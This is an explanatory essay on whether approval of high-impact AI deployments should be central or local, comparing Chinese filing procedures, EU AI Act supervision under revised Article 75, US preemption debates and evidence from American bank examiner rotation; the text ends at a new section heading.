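# Central or Local Approval of High-Impact AI Deployments

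## What is approved, by whom, and what moving the decision changes

Some deployments of artificial intelligence (AI) need permission before they go ahead. A developer may need a national government to clear a powerful AI model before releasing it. A company may need a certification body to pass its medical software before selling it, and may need planning permission from a city council before anyone builds the data centre that runs the software. Each of these decisions is an approval, as is any permission that a developer needs in practice even though no statute requires it. The body that decides is the approver. Centralisation means moving the decision to a body responsible for a larger territory, such as from a city to a state or from a nation to the European Union (EU).

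Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a typical exchange from a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wanted one national standard that companies could follow in all 50 US states. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected that a proposed three-year block on state laws would stop states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Both were talking mostly about who should write the rules, which is a separate question from who should approve a given system. Who should approve it may depend on what needs approval.

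### Four things that can need approval

Suppose a hospital wants software to rank arriving emergency patients by urgency. The company selling this triage tool licensed a general-purpose model, which can handle a wide range of tasks, from a large developer, then added medical data and an interface. A nurse types in symptoms and vital signs, the software sends them to a data centre, and a ranking comes back. A government could require approval at four points along that chain.

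One thing a regulator can approve is the release of a model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of licensing for AI, separates three steps that could require approval, which are training the model, publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it) and giving access to it through the developer's own servers. In 2026 the US government came close to requiring approval for the last of these. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, OpenAI limited its new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and its chief executive told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The review was nominally voluntary, but customers still needed an official's approval before using the model.

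Approval can also apply to the product, here the triage tool. EU law requires many products to pass a conformity assessment, a check before sale or use that they meet the legal requirements. The EU AI Act's specific requirements for AI in medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A good model can still make a bad triage tool. If the company tuned it on adult patients, the tool might underestimate how ill children are, and whoever approved the model months earlier could not have caught this because they had no triage tool to examine.

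How the tool is used in a particular place is a separate question. A teaching hospital where a senior doctor checks every ranking faces a different risk from a rural clinic with one nurse on duty at night, even though both use the same software. In *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, Dedyaev (2026) compared thirty government deployments of AI and found that federal agencies mostly used it for surveillance and enforcement, cities for everyday services, and states for a mixture. The cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common each pattern is, but they suggest that approving a technology leaves much undecided about how people will use it.

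The last approval covers the physical site, a data centre that needs land, electricity and often water. The planners who decide on it consider flooding and traffic, but rarely what the AI will be used for, such as triage.

American proposals to centralise treat these objects differently. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would override many state AI laws, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, notes that it would let states keep their zoning laws, including the power to decide where AI infrastructure goes, and the rules for their own use of AI. A draft bill in June would have let states regulate the use of AI systems but not how developers build them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A country could therefore centralise approval of the model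 behind the triage tool and leave decisions about the hospital and the data centre to local bodies.

### Rules, approvals and supervision

A legislature or agency writes a rule for a whole class of cases. An approver looks at one case and approves it, rejects it, or approves it with conditions. A supervisor monitors what happens after approval and can carry out inspections, impose fines or order changes.

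A rule can govern how AI is used without requiring anyone to approve it. Texas now requires health care providers to disclose when they use AI to interact with consumers, as AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports. A Texas hospital subject to that rule must tell patients about its triage tool, but the rule doesn't require it to get permission first. A regulator can also supervise companies without approving their products in advance. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can now open investigations, compel companies to produce information, carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company might not face any of these powers until after its product is on sale.

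Supervision after release becomes harder to distinguish from approval before it when a supervisor can withdraw a product at will. In June 2026, days after the developer Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar every foreign national from it. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said that complying meant disabling the model for all its customers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model, one at or near the limit of current capability. That seems right as a description of incentives, because a developer that has watched a rival lose its product in an evening will ask before releasing its own.

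Rules, approvals and supervision can sit at different levels of government. The AI Act is one text for the whole EU, but *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) describes a structure in which each member state has its own national authorities to apply much of it. A single national agency could also vary its decisions by local circumstances, for example by licensing the triage tool for hospitals with a doctor on duty all night and refusing it for clinics without one. So a company may be able to work under one rulebook even with several approvers, and a town may have its circumstances taken seriously without making the decision itself.

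### How a decision moves up

The levels of authority, from lowest to highest, are the city, the state or province, the nation, the EU (in Europe), and international bodies. For AI, the international level exists mostly in proposals such as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Decisions move to a higher level by four main routes.

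Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. Mermin (2009), in *Preemption*, a guide for public health officials, gives the example of American towns, which can block almost any development except cell phone towers because federal law overrides local bans on them. States can override cities in the same way. Preemption takes a power away from the lower government but does not necessarily give it to another body. If Congress barred states from licensing triage tools and created no federal licence, no one would have the power to approve the tools. Mermin reports that sceptics suspect businesses campaigning for uniform rules of wanting roughly that outcome.

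Exclusive competence means that the law allows only one body to act on a class of cases. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that since July 2026 the EU's AI Office has had exclusive supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would therefore generally supervise the triage tool if the model's developer also made it, but national authorities would still supervise a tool that worked identically if an independent software company made it.

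In a call-in, a higher authority takes a single application away from the lower one and decides it. In England, *Planning applications*, the government's account of the practice, explains that the minister will normally do this only if a proposal conflicts with national policy in important ways or is nationally significant. Welsh ministers have the same power, and they used it on 11 November 2026 for a large data centre in Cardiff, less than a day before the council's planning committee was due to meet. Shipton (2026), in *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*, reports that they saw issues of more than local importance, including transport, energy and flood risk. Local opponents of the scheme celebrated. The council owned the land and had agreed to sell it to the developer, and the opponents did not trust it to judge its own deal.

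Central government can override a local body on appeal after it has refused permission. Buckinghamshire Council twice turned down a data centre at Iver, west of London. Ministers took over the developer's second appeal and granted permission in July 2025. Computer Weekly's *UK government 'blindly accepted' Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed* reports that two campaign groups went to court, and in January 2026 the government conceded a "serious logical error" in its decision. It had waived an environmental assessment because of protective measures that the permission did not fully secure. In England only the applicant can appeal, so this route mostly turns refusals into approvals.

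Preemption and exclusive competence fix in advance who decides. Call-in and appeal leave the local approver in place, but that approver knows a higher authority may take the case.

### Floors and ceilings

Preemption comes in two forms. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets stricter state or local rules stand. Mermin's example is the Clean Water Act, under which states may adopt tougher pollution standards than the national one. A federal ceiling lets no other standard stand. Federal law on pesticide labels is of this kind: a state could not insist on the word "poison" in red letters unless the federal rule already did. (The name misleads a little, since a ceiling rules out weaker state standards as well as stronger ones.)

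Under a floor, the triage company needs federal approval, and a state can still impose its own conditions or refuse. Under a ceiling, federal approval is final. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that the two are therefore not mirror images. A ceiling is a "unitary federal choice", so no other institution may correct the federal body if it has poor information or lets its standards go out of date. Defenders of ceilings answer that the decision is meant to be final so that manufacturers can plan around it. Buzbee's argument is strongest against lax federal decisions, because a floor does not let states approve a deployment that the federal body has wrongly refused.

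Congress is now considering this choice. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill covering developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, originally would have barred states from adding new obligations in three areas, including outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026, one of its two sponsors announced a rewrite that would make the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would then have to judge which state laws are "more protective", a difficulty raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). For a tool that ranks patients by urgency, a state rule that a nurse must confirm every ranking looks stricter. A rule that the tool must rank doubtful cases as urgent is harder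 to judge, because it protects those patients but makes everyone else wait longer.

### Four criteria for comparing approvers

Consistency means deciding cases alike when they are alike in the ways that matter. One can measure it by giving two approvers the same files and counting how often they agree. Treating the teaching hospital and the night clinic identically would be uniform, but it would not be consistent if their difference in staffing matters.

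Local knowledge consists of facts about a place, its institutions and its people that bear on the decision and are hard to pass on to a central authority. One line of a report is enough to record that the Cardiff site is a park-and-ride serving a hospital, but it takes longer to find out how the night staff would get to work without it. Local knowledge has affected a decision when a condition or refusal rests on a fact that someone local supplied and the applicant's papers left out.

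Accountability is the approver's duty to explain its decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Published reasons are its most visible sign, and their absence is equally visible. In 2019 the minister responsible for planning in England told Parliament that call-in was ["the exception rather than the rule"](S5)

Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 26th March 2019* (2019) reproduces the statement. The minister also stopped giving reasons for calling cases in or declining to, according to Local Government Lawyer. Reasons are only half of the definition. At Iver, the government withdrew its own approval only after a court case.

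Responsiveness is how quickly and how closely an approver's decisions follow new facts and the wishes of those affected. The time between an incident report and a changed decision measures speed, but closeness is harder to measure. The Commerce Department moved against Fable 5 within days, but an order addressed to foreign nationals ended up cutting off American customers too.

### What older approval regimes can teach

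Various levels of government have approved dams, medicines, aircraft and banks for decades, but approval of AI has almost no record to study. In all these cases, an applicant who knows more than the approver wants to do something useful and possibly dangerous, and the risk often falls on people other than those who gain. Proposals for approving AI borrow freely from the older regimes. Mark and Scher, for example, draw on the US aviation regulator, which certifies an aircraft's design separately from its manufacture, on the drug regulator's stage-by-stage review, and on the nuclear regulator's separate permits for building and running a reactor.

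How well the comparison holds depends on what is being approved. A data centre is an ordinary large project, so evidence about power stations or airports applies with little adjustment. The triage tool has a fair amount in common with a medical device. The comparison is weakest for the release of a model.

A local approver's mistake can spread further with an AI model than with a dam. If a province wrongly approves a dam, most of the damage is along the river. A model released from one city can be in use on every continent the same day. Aircraft are a closer comparison because one approved design yields many planes, but a factory still has to build each one. Central control can also withdraw a model just as suddenly, as Anthropic's customers found, but only while it runs on the developer's servers, because nobody can reliably recall published weights.

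Software also changes after approval. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that "the model" may stop being a fixed thing if developers find ways to let it keep learning by constantly adjusting its weights. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, so the definition of "substantial" matters a great deal. Novelli and colleagues would exclude routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) unless it clearly adds risk, for instance by removing safety layers. They also suggest borrowing a practice from medical regulation, in which the company submits a plan of expected changes with the product and the regulator approves both together. The triage company could then retrain its tool each winter on new flu data without applying again. Such plans cannot cover changes that nobody foresaw. *A Framework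 for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* favours regulating the firm, including all its models and internal practices, over regulating individual models. An approver would then act more like a bank supervisor, who licenses an institution and keeps watching it, than like a planning committee voting once on a dam.

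## How China, the European Union and the United States divide authority over AI

China requires almost every AI service offered to the public to pass a government review before launch. The EU requires a check before sale only for certain high-risk systems, and it has postponed those checks to 2027 and 2028. The US has no general approval requirement for AI. Its federal review of frontier models is nominally voluntary, and the American debate over centralisation is mostly about who may impose duties on developers.

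### China: national review of models, local review of applications

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has a counterpart office in each province. Interim rules in force since August 2023 cover generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. A provider must file its service if it has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise the public, but the rules define neither term. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) report in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that in practice the requirement reaches all public-facing AI services, including foreign ones. A company that does not file may be unable to launch and risks removal from app stores, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible.

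A company that built its own model, or changed someone else's, needs a full filing, which the provincial office reviews first and then the CAC. A company whose application calls a model that has already been through filing needs only a registration, which the local office handles. According to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), a consultancy's handbook for foreign companies, the requirement depends on whether the company changes the model itself. Writing prompts and designing an interface usually require only a registration, while fine-tuning the weights or running an open-source model independently usually requires a full filing.

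Suppose the company behind the triage tool offered a version to the public in China. It would probably need a filing if it had retrained the model on its medical data, but registration might be enough if it left the model unchanged and supplied passages from a medical database with each question. Sabio advises companies in that position to ask the local office, because the answer depends on how much the database changes the tool's output. The local office therefore helps decide whether a case goes to the national regulator.

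*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for applicants published by the industry bureau of the southern city of Guangzhou, sets out the filing procedure in six steps. The company notifies the provincial cyberspace office, collects a form, prepares its documents and runs its own evaluation. It then submits a file that includes a safety assessment, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with content moderation switched off so that officials can see what the model produces without the filter. Provincial officials read the documents and test the model. If they are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and resubmits. Otherwise, they send the case to the CAC, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. A company that passes gets a filing number, while one that fails at the national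 stage has to start over.

Scholars have disagreed about whether "filing" in China means more than giving notice. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes one scholar who thought companies merely registered their safety assessments with local offices. Another thought regulators ran a licensing system by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Chinese lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 supported the second view, describing repeated rounds of testing and fine-tuning that were mainly concerned with controlling content. One said a company cannot really fail because it can always adjust the model and try again, though this may take some companies a long time. If a company can't launch until an official accepts its file, the procedure is a form of approval, and Pi and colleagues classify it as one. They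 also found no explicit legal basis for the consultations and tests in local offices, which take up much of an applicant's effort.

Registration is lighter. The Guangzhou guide does not require registrants to submit the safety assessment report, and Sabio describes a review that concentrates on the application's functions, data flows and output controls, because officials have already examined the model. The guide and Sabio differ on who makes the final decision. The guide, which is undated, says applications on both routes go up to the national regulator, whereas Sabio says the local office decides most registrations. The CAC's own figures fit Sabio's account better, since the CAC attributes registrations to local authorities, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

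Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company took the electric CLA's voice assistant through the full filing. Beijing's city authorities recommended the assistant for filing, and several national bodies then reviewed it, including the CAC under its Communist Party name. By November 2025 it had become the first product of a foreign company to pass in Beijing (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing*, 2025). The company could then put the assistant in an expected 70,000 cars a year.

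The city did not explain why Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant needed a filing rather than the lighter registration. The assistant runs on Skylark, a model from the Chinese company Douyin, and Sabio lists in-car assistants among the typical candidates for registration. Mercedes-Benz may have modified the model or run its own copy, either of which would normally rule out registration.

More applicants now use the local route than the national one. In the four months to 31 October 2026, providers completed 357 local registrations and 257 national filings. In 2025, filings outnumbered registrations by 446 to 330, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The four-month figures are the difference between Sabio's totals for 30 June (988 filings and 598 registrations) and the totals for 31 October (1,245 and 955), which Global Times'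 *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms inspected* (2026) reports from a CAC notice of 20 November.

Some shift of this kind was likely, because each model that passes national review can support many applications that don't need that review. The shift also reduces the CAC's workload. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models.

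### Do Chinese provinces differ?

China has no uniform national checklist for registration and no statutory deadline, according to Sabio, so the documents, the testing and the order of steps depend on the local office. Companies should allow several weeks to several months. For filings, some lawyers told Bit Wise that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only passed documents to the CAC. Bit Wise guessed that both accounts might be true, but of different provinces.

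The best evidence on speed comes from Beijing. At a press conference in February 2026, city officials said one-on-one guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If the figure is right, local help can halve the time an applicant spends on a procedure that ends with a national decision. But the figure comes from the city itself and compares only Beijing's own filing times before and after. No other province has published a comparable figure.

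Strictness is even harder to compare, because the government publishes only successful filings. Beijing had about 30% of the national total in January 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). That could reflect a helpful office, but it could equally reflect where AI companies have their headquarters. Some local governments also have a conflict of interest, because they reward companies for getting approved. Pi and colleagues found that Shenzhen offers companies subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they get onto China's older algorithm register. Bit Wise's sources called that register's online procedure largely a formality. The national review limits the harm a lenient province can do with a filing, but a registration may not get a second review.

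Apple's experience suggests that the national stage can matter far more than anything a province does. Apple began submitting parts of its AI service, Apple Intelligence, in early 2025, and China suspended the application that June, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*, a Russian trade report. The CAC cleared the service for phones on 8 July 2026, Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* reports. Shanghai's cyberspace regulator announced the version for tablets and laptops on 9 November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). Apple waited well over a year for clearance of the phone version, while Beijing's average was falling to two months.

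Official scrutiny continues after a provider passes the review. Providers must report changes to their filed information within ten working days. Global Times reports that in 2026 the police inspected registered models and services across the country and found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the companies they visited. At one leading developer, suppliers were hiring and training data labellers without the developer's knowledge. The police did not explain how they chose the companies, so the share may not hold for the whole industry. Still, applicants submit their labelling rules with a filing, and the police found large gaps between some companies' written policies and their practices. Two levels of review had evidently missed some of these problems. Pi and colleagues had already doubted that officials could verify such detailed submissions.

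### The European Union: who checks before sale, and who supervises after

Under the AI Act, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market (the provider) is responsible for getting it assessed. In many cases, no public authority has to approve the system before sale. The act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Providers assess the systems for these uses themselves, except that biometric systems, which identify or classify people by their physical features, can need an outside assessor. AI inside a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, follows that product's procedure. This often involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to test and certify products.

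Public authorities get involved mainly after sale, and the original act divided their work by what they supervised. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervised general-purpose models. The Office also had powers over systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale and can order them off the market, supervised nearly everything else.

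In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved part of this authority to the EU level by rewriting Article 75 of the act. The revised article gives the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the company that did, and over AI in very large platforms and search engines. Covering corporate groups prevents a developer from changing its supervisor by selling the system through a subsidiary.

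The exclusive competence covers the companies that provide these systems. An employer that only uses one, for instance to screen job applicants, still answers to its national authority.

Article 75 returns several kinds of system to national authorities even when one company made both the model and the system. They are

- AI related to products under EU safety law
- AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
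- certain systems provided by law enforcement bodies, border agencies and financial institutions
- AI for the administration of justice.

Under the first exception, national authorities keep authority over the triage tool if it counts as a medical device, even if the model's developer also built the tool. The regulation's preamble justifies the exceptions on the grounds that some fields already have specialised supervisors, and a medical device regulator probably knows more about triage than the AI Office.

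These exceptions also narrow the AI Office's power under Article 75, which makes it responsible for conformity assessment before sale whenever a high-risk system under its supervision needs a third-party assessment. Most regulated products are outside its supervision, and biometric systems are the only listed use that can need an outside assessor. For now the power covers little more than biometric systems from companies that also make the underlying model, or biometric systems inside very large platforms. The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, so the same kind of organisation examines the system even though legal responsibility has moved to Brussels. These bodies act on the Commission's behalf and charge the provider directly, and the Commission can take the task away from one that performs badly.

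National authorities lose the power to act alone against a company that the AI Office supervises. If one of them suspects a breach, it can send the Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and identifies the rules at issue. The Office must reply within four months, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. The deadline applies only to that reply, and the investigation could take much longer. A national authority with evidence of harm in its own country may therefore wait four months to learn that the Office will not act.

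The AI Office must also share information with national authorities. Providers under the Office report serious incidents to it, and it must promptly pass the details to the authority in the country where the provider is based, even if the incident happened elsewhere. The Office must also notify a country's authority before restricting or withdrawing a system in that country's market.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament backed the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A system already on sale when the rules begin to apply can generally stay on sale without meeting them until its provider significantly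 changes its design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The preamble attributes the delay partly to national governments, which were late in setting up their authorities and the arrangements for assessment. This is a drawback of spreading the work across 27 states, because a common starting date could not work until companies in every state had those bodies in place. But the delay does not clearly support centralisation, because the preamble gives equal weight to the late arrival of technical standards, which European organisations write at the Commission's request. The AI Office's capacity is also uncertain. The regulation requires the Commission to give it adequate staff and money but leaves the amounts to the ordinary budget process.

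### The United States: a contest over duties

Most American AI laws impose duties on companies without requiring them to get approval first. California's AB 2013, for example, makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A developer that posts its summary can release the model without official approval, and the state acts only if the developer breaks the rule. The US has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and states supply many of the binding rules for particular uses, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. So the American dispute over preemption is mainly about which level of government may impose duties. It also affects approval, because a federal ban on state AI laws would usually stop a state from creating its own licence.

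Congress has tried several times to limit the states' power to regulate AI. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach similar limits to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

President Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to any money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme that was not needed for building networks. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. Colorado's attorney general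 threatened to sue over the order, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

The order also called for Congress to set a national standard, and the White House released its framework for one in March 2026. Lennett notes that the framework opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and relies on existing agencies and industry-written standards. The framework would take power from the states without giving any one federal body the job of approving AI systems.

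Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered more federal regulation in exchange for a three-year block on state rules for building models. Their draft bill of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have applied to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, disclose their risk assessments before each release, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Independent auditors would have checked them every six months, and violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million each per day.

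The developer publishes its assessment and releases the model when it chooses, without needing government approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, would have certified only the auditors. The draft would still have displaced AB 2013 and, in the sponsors' word, "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Critics told Tech Times that federalizing those laws was hard to distinguish from abolishing them.

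The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced on 23 July, narrowed the preemption to new state obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November rewrite replaced this narrower preemption with a federal floor, though the full text had still not been released on 29 November, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

### One rulebook or fifty

The industry argues that a company selling across the country should not have to follow dozens of different laws. Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the June draft, warned of falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws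 would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

That number supports the argument less than it seems to. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because companies would adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the number depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is also an estimate for the federal budget, so it doesn't measure what a company spends to meet different requirements in, say, California and Connecticut, which is the cost the patchwork argument is about. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Companies have to comply only with those 131, and many of them will not apply to any given company.

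Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and has not. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers a "backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, opposed any preemption of state power over the development or use of AI. Fiefia's complaint that three years is a lifetime in AI is strongest against proposals like the 2025 moratorium, which would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal duties, and weaker against a bill that comes with audits and fines. Some states have kept passing AI laws. In May 2026 the CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it would fragment regulation, but the governor signed it.

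The industry's argument is stronger for rules on how to build a model than for rules on how to use one. A developer can't sensibly train a different model for each state, so conflicting rules on development would be a serious problem. But a hospital in Texas can tell its patients about the triage tool, as Texas law requires, while a hospital elsewhere uses the same tool under different rules. The June draft reflected this difference by leaving the regulation of use to the states. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the new Congress begins in January 2027, the bill will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

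## When a central approver decides like cases alike

Two approvers can give the same company different answers even when they apply the same rules. Suppose a rule says that the triage tool must be safe for the patients it will rank, and the company sends identical files to approvers in two states. Officials in the first state may be lenient because the company employs people there. The second state may have a statistician who notices that the test data included hardly any children. The two offices may also interpret the rule differently, with one counting children who arrive at an adult emergency department and the other ignoring them. Within either office, one reviewer may be stricter than another.

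Giving the decision to one national body can remove the differences between the two offices. It does nothing by itself about the two colleagues.

### How much a merger can remove

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely scores are scattered. When several authorities score the same file, the total splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between authorities + average variance within them

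Suppose four reviewers score the triage tool's risk out of 100. The two at authority A give it 43 and 51, and the two at authority B give it 49 and 57. A's average is 47 and B's is 53, each 3 points from the overall average of 50, so the variance between authorities is 9. Every reviewer is 4 points from their own authority's average, so the variance within authorities is 16. The total variance is 25.

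If the authorities merge and both pairs of reviewers come to centre on 50, their scores become 46, 54, 46 and 54, with a variance of 16. The merger has removed 9 of the original 25, or 36%, the most it can remove if individual reviewers still differ as much as before. It will remove less if the old offices survive as regional branches with their own habits. The applicant may not notice any improvement. If the approver refuses every tool that scores above 50, two of the four reviewers would refuse this one both before and after the merger.

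With the numbers reversed, 16 between and 9 within, the same merger would remove 64%. The case for centralising therefore depends on which part is larger, and AI approval is too new to supply either number. (Variance also measures only scatter. Four reviewers who all score a harmless tool at 80 are perfectly consistent and wrong.)

### Two supervisors at the same bank

American banks provide unusually good evidence on how authorities differ. A bank with a state charter answers to a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Comparing supervisors is normally difficult because banks can choose their charters, and a weak bank may seek a lenient regulator. But under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners began taking turns at the same banks, every 12 months or every 18 for smaller ones. A fixed schedule determined which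 examiner came next, regardless of the bank's condition.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013) to study 45,102 examination ratings at 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns). State and federal examiners apply the same rules, but the federal ratings were on average 0.095 points worse. Ratings rarely change, so this gap equals about a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time.

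Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of the harsher ones, which took a bank's rating to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. The paper describes federal examiners as downgrading almost twice as often as state examiners, and the ratio in its table is 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for the harsher ones. The gap was widest in the score for a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

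A gap of this size accounts for less than 3% of the variance in a bank's rating over time. The rest includes real changes in the bank's health and disagreement among individual examiners, and the study did not separate the two. So the rotation shows that the two kinds of authority differ systematically, but it can't show that merging them would remove most of the inconsistency.

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the states' leniency. Concern for the local economy had the most support. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider. Scarce resources also seemed to contribute, since states that spent more of their budget on training or had more experienced examiners gave banks ratings closer to the federal ones, but these effects were smaller and less certain. The study found no support for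 corruption. If examiners had been lenient in the hope of being hired by banks, the lenient states should have sent more examiners into finance, but they sent fewer, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as a sign of less capable staff.

The state examiners' leniency may have done harm, but the evidence is uncertain. Banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners did were more likely to become "problem banks" later. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap was associated with a 40% increase in that likelihood. But this link may be partly built into the measure, because a problem bank is by definition one rated 4 or 5, and federal examiners give more bad ratings. The gap was also wider in states where more banks failed, though the authors caution against reading the state comparisons as cause and effect. A recession can cause banks to fail and make state examiners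 more lenient at the same time. The link with failure rates also disappeared when the authors included other measures of distress, such as the share of problem banks in each state.

### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the state regulators' professional association, had objected to an earlier draft, which Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) released that January. In a letter to the researchers, CSBS (2012) complained that they did not understand how examinations work. State and federal examiners share their findings, often attend the same meetings with a bank's management, and agree on the rating in joint examinations, so nobody can attribute that rating to one side.

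This objection barely weakens the study. If examiners confer before rating a bank, their ratings should converge, but the study still found a gap. The result also held when the researchers dropped the larger FDIC-supervised banks, where joint examinations are the norm. CSBS was right that regulators can change a rating between examinations, which the draft had denied, and that they often did so during the financial crisis. But the draft also found a smaller gap in the years before the crisis.

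CSBS's objection about motive was more successful. The draft had suggested that banks might have captured their state regulators, since large banks pay the states higher fees and seemed to get gentler treatment. CSBS called this unsubstantiated and insulting. The version from a year later tested many more measures of corruption and dropped the claim. State examiners still looked more lenient towards large banks, but the new version noted that large banks also employ more people and are harder to examine.

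The letter also pointed out that, in the draft, the FDIC made 58% of the upgrades at the banks it shared with states. That made it seem readier than the states to move ratings in both directions. But its share was less than half in the 2013 version, at 46%, so this result deserves little weight. The FDIC's share of downgrades changed much less, from 65% to 60%.

CSBS's most persuasive argument was that the harsher rating isn't necessarily the correct one. Examiners use judgement, and regions were in very different economic trouble. CSBS added in its letter that federal regulators had never classed any of the largest banks rescued in the crisis as a problem. I think this rebuts the claim that federal examiners were better, but the finding about consistency still stands, because a bank's rating depended partly on which regulator's turn it was to examine it.

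### What happened when supervision moved up

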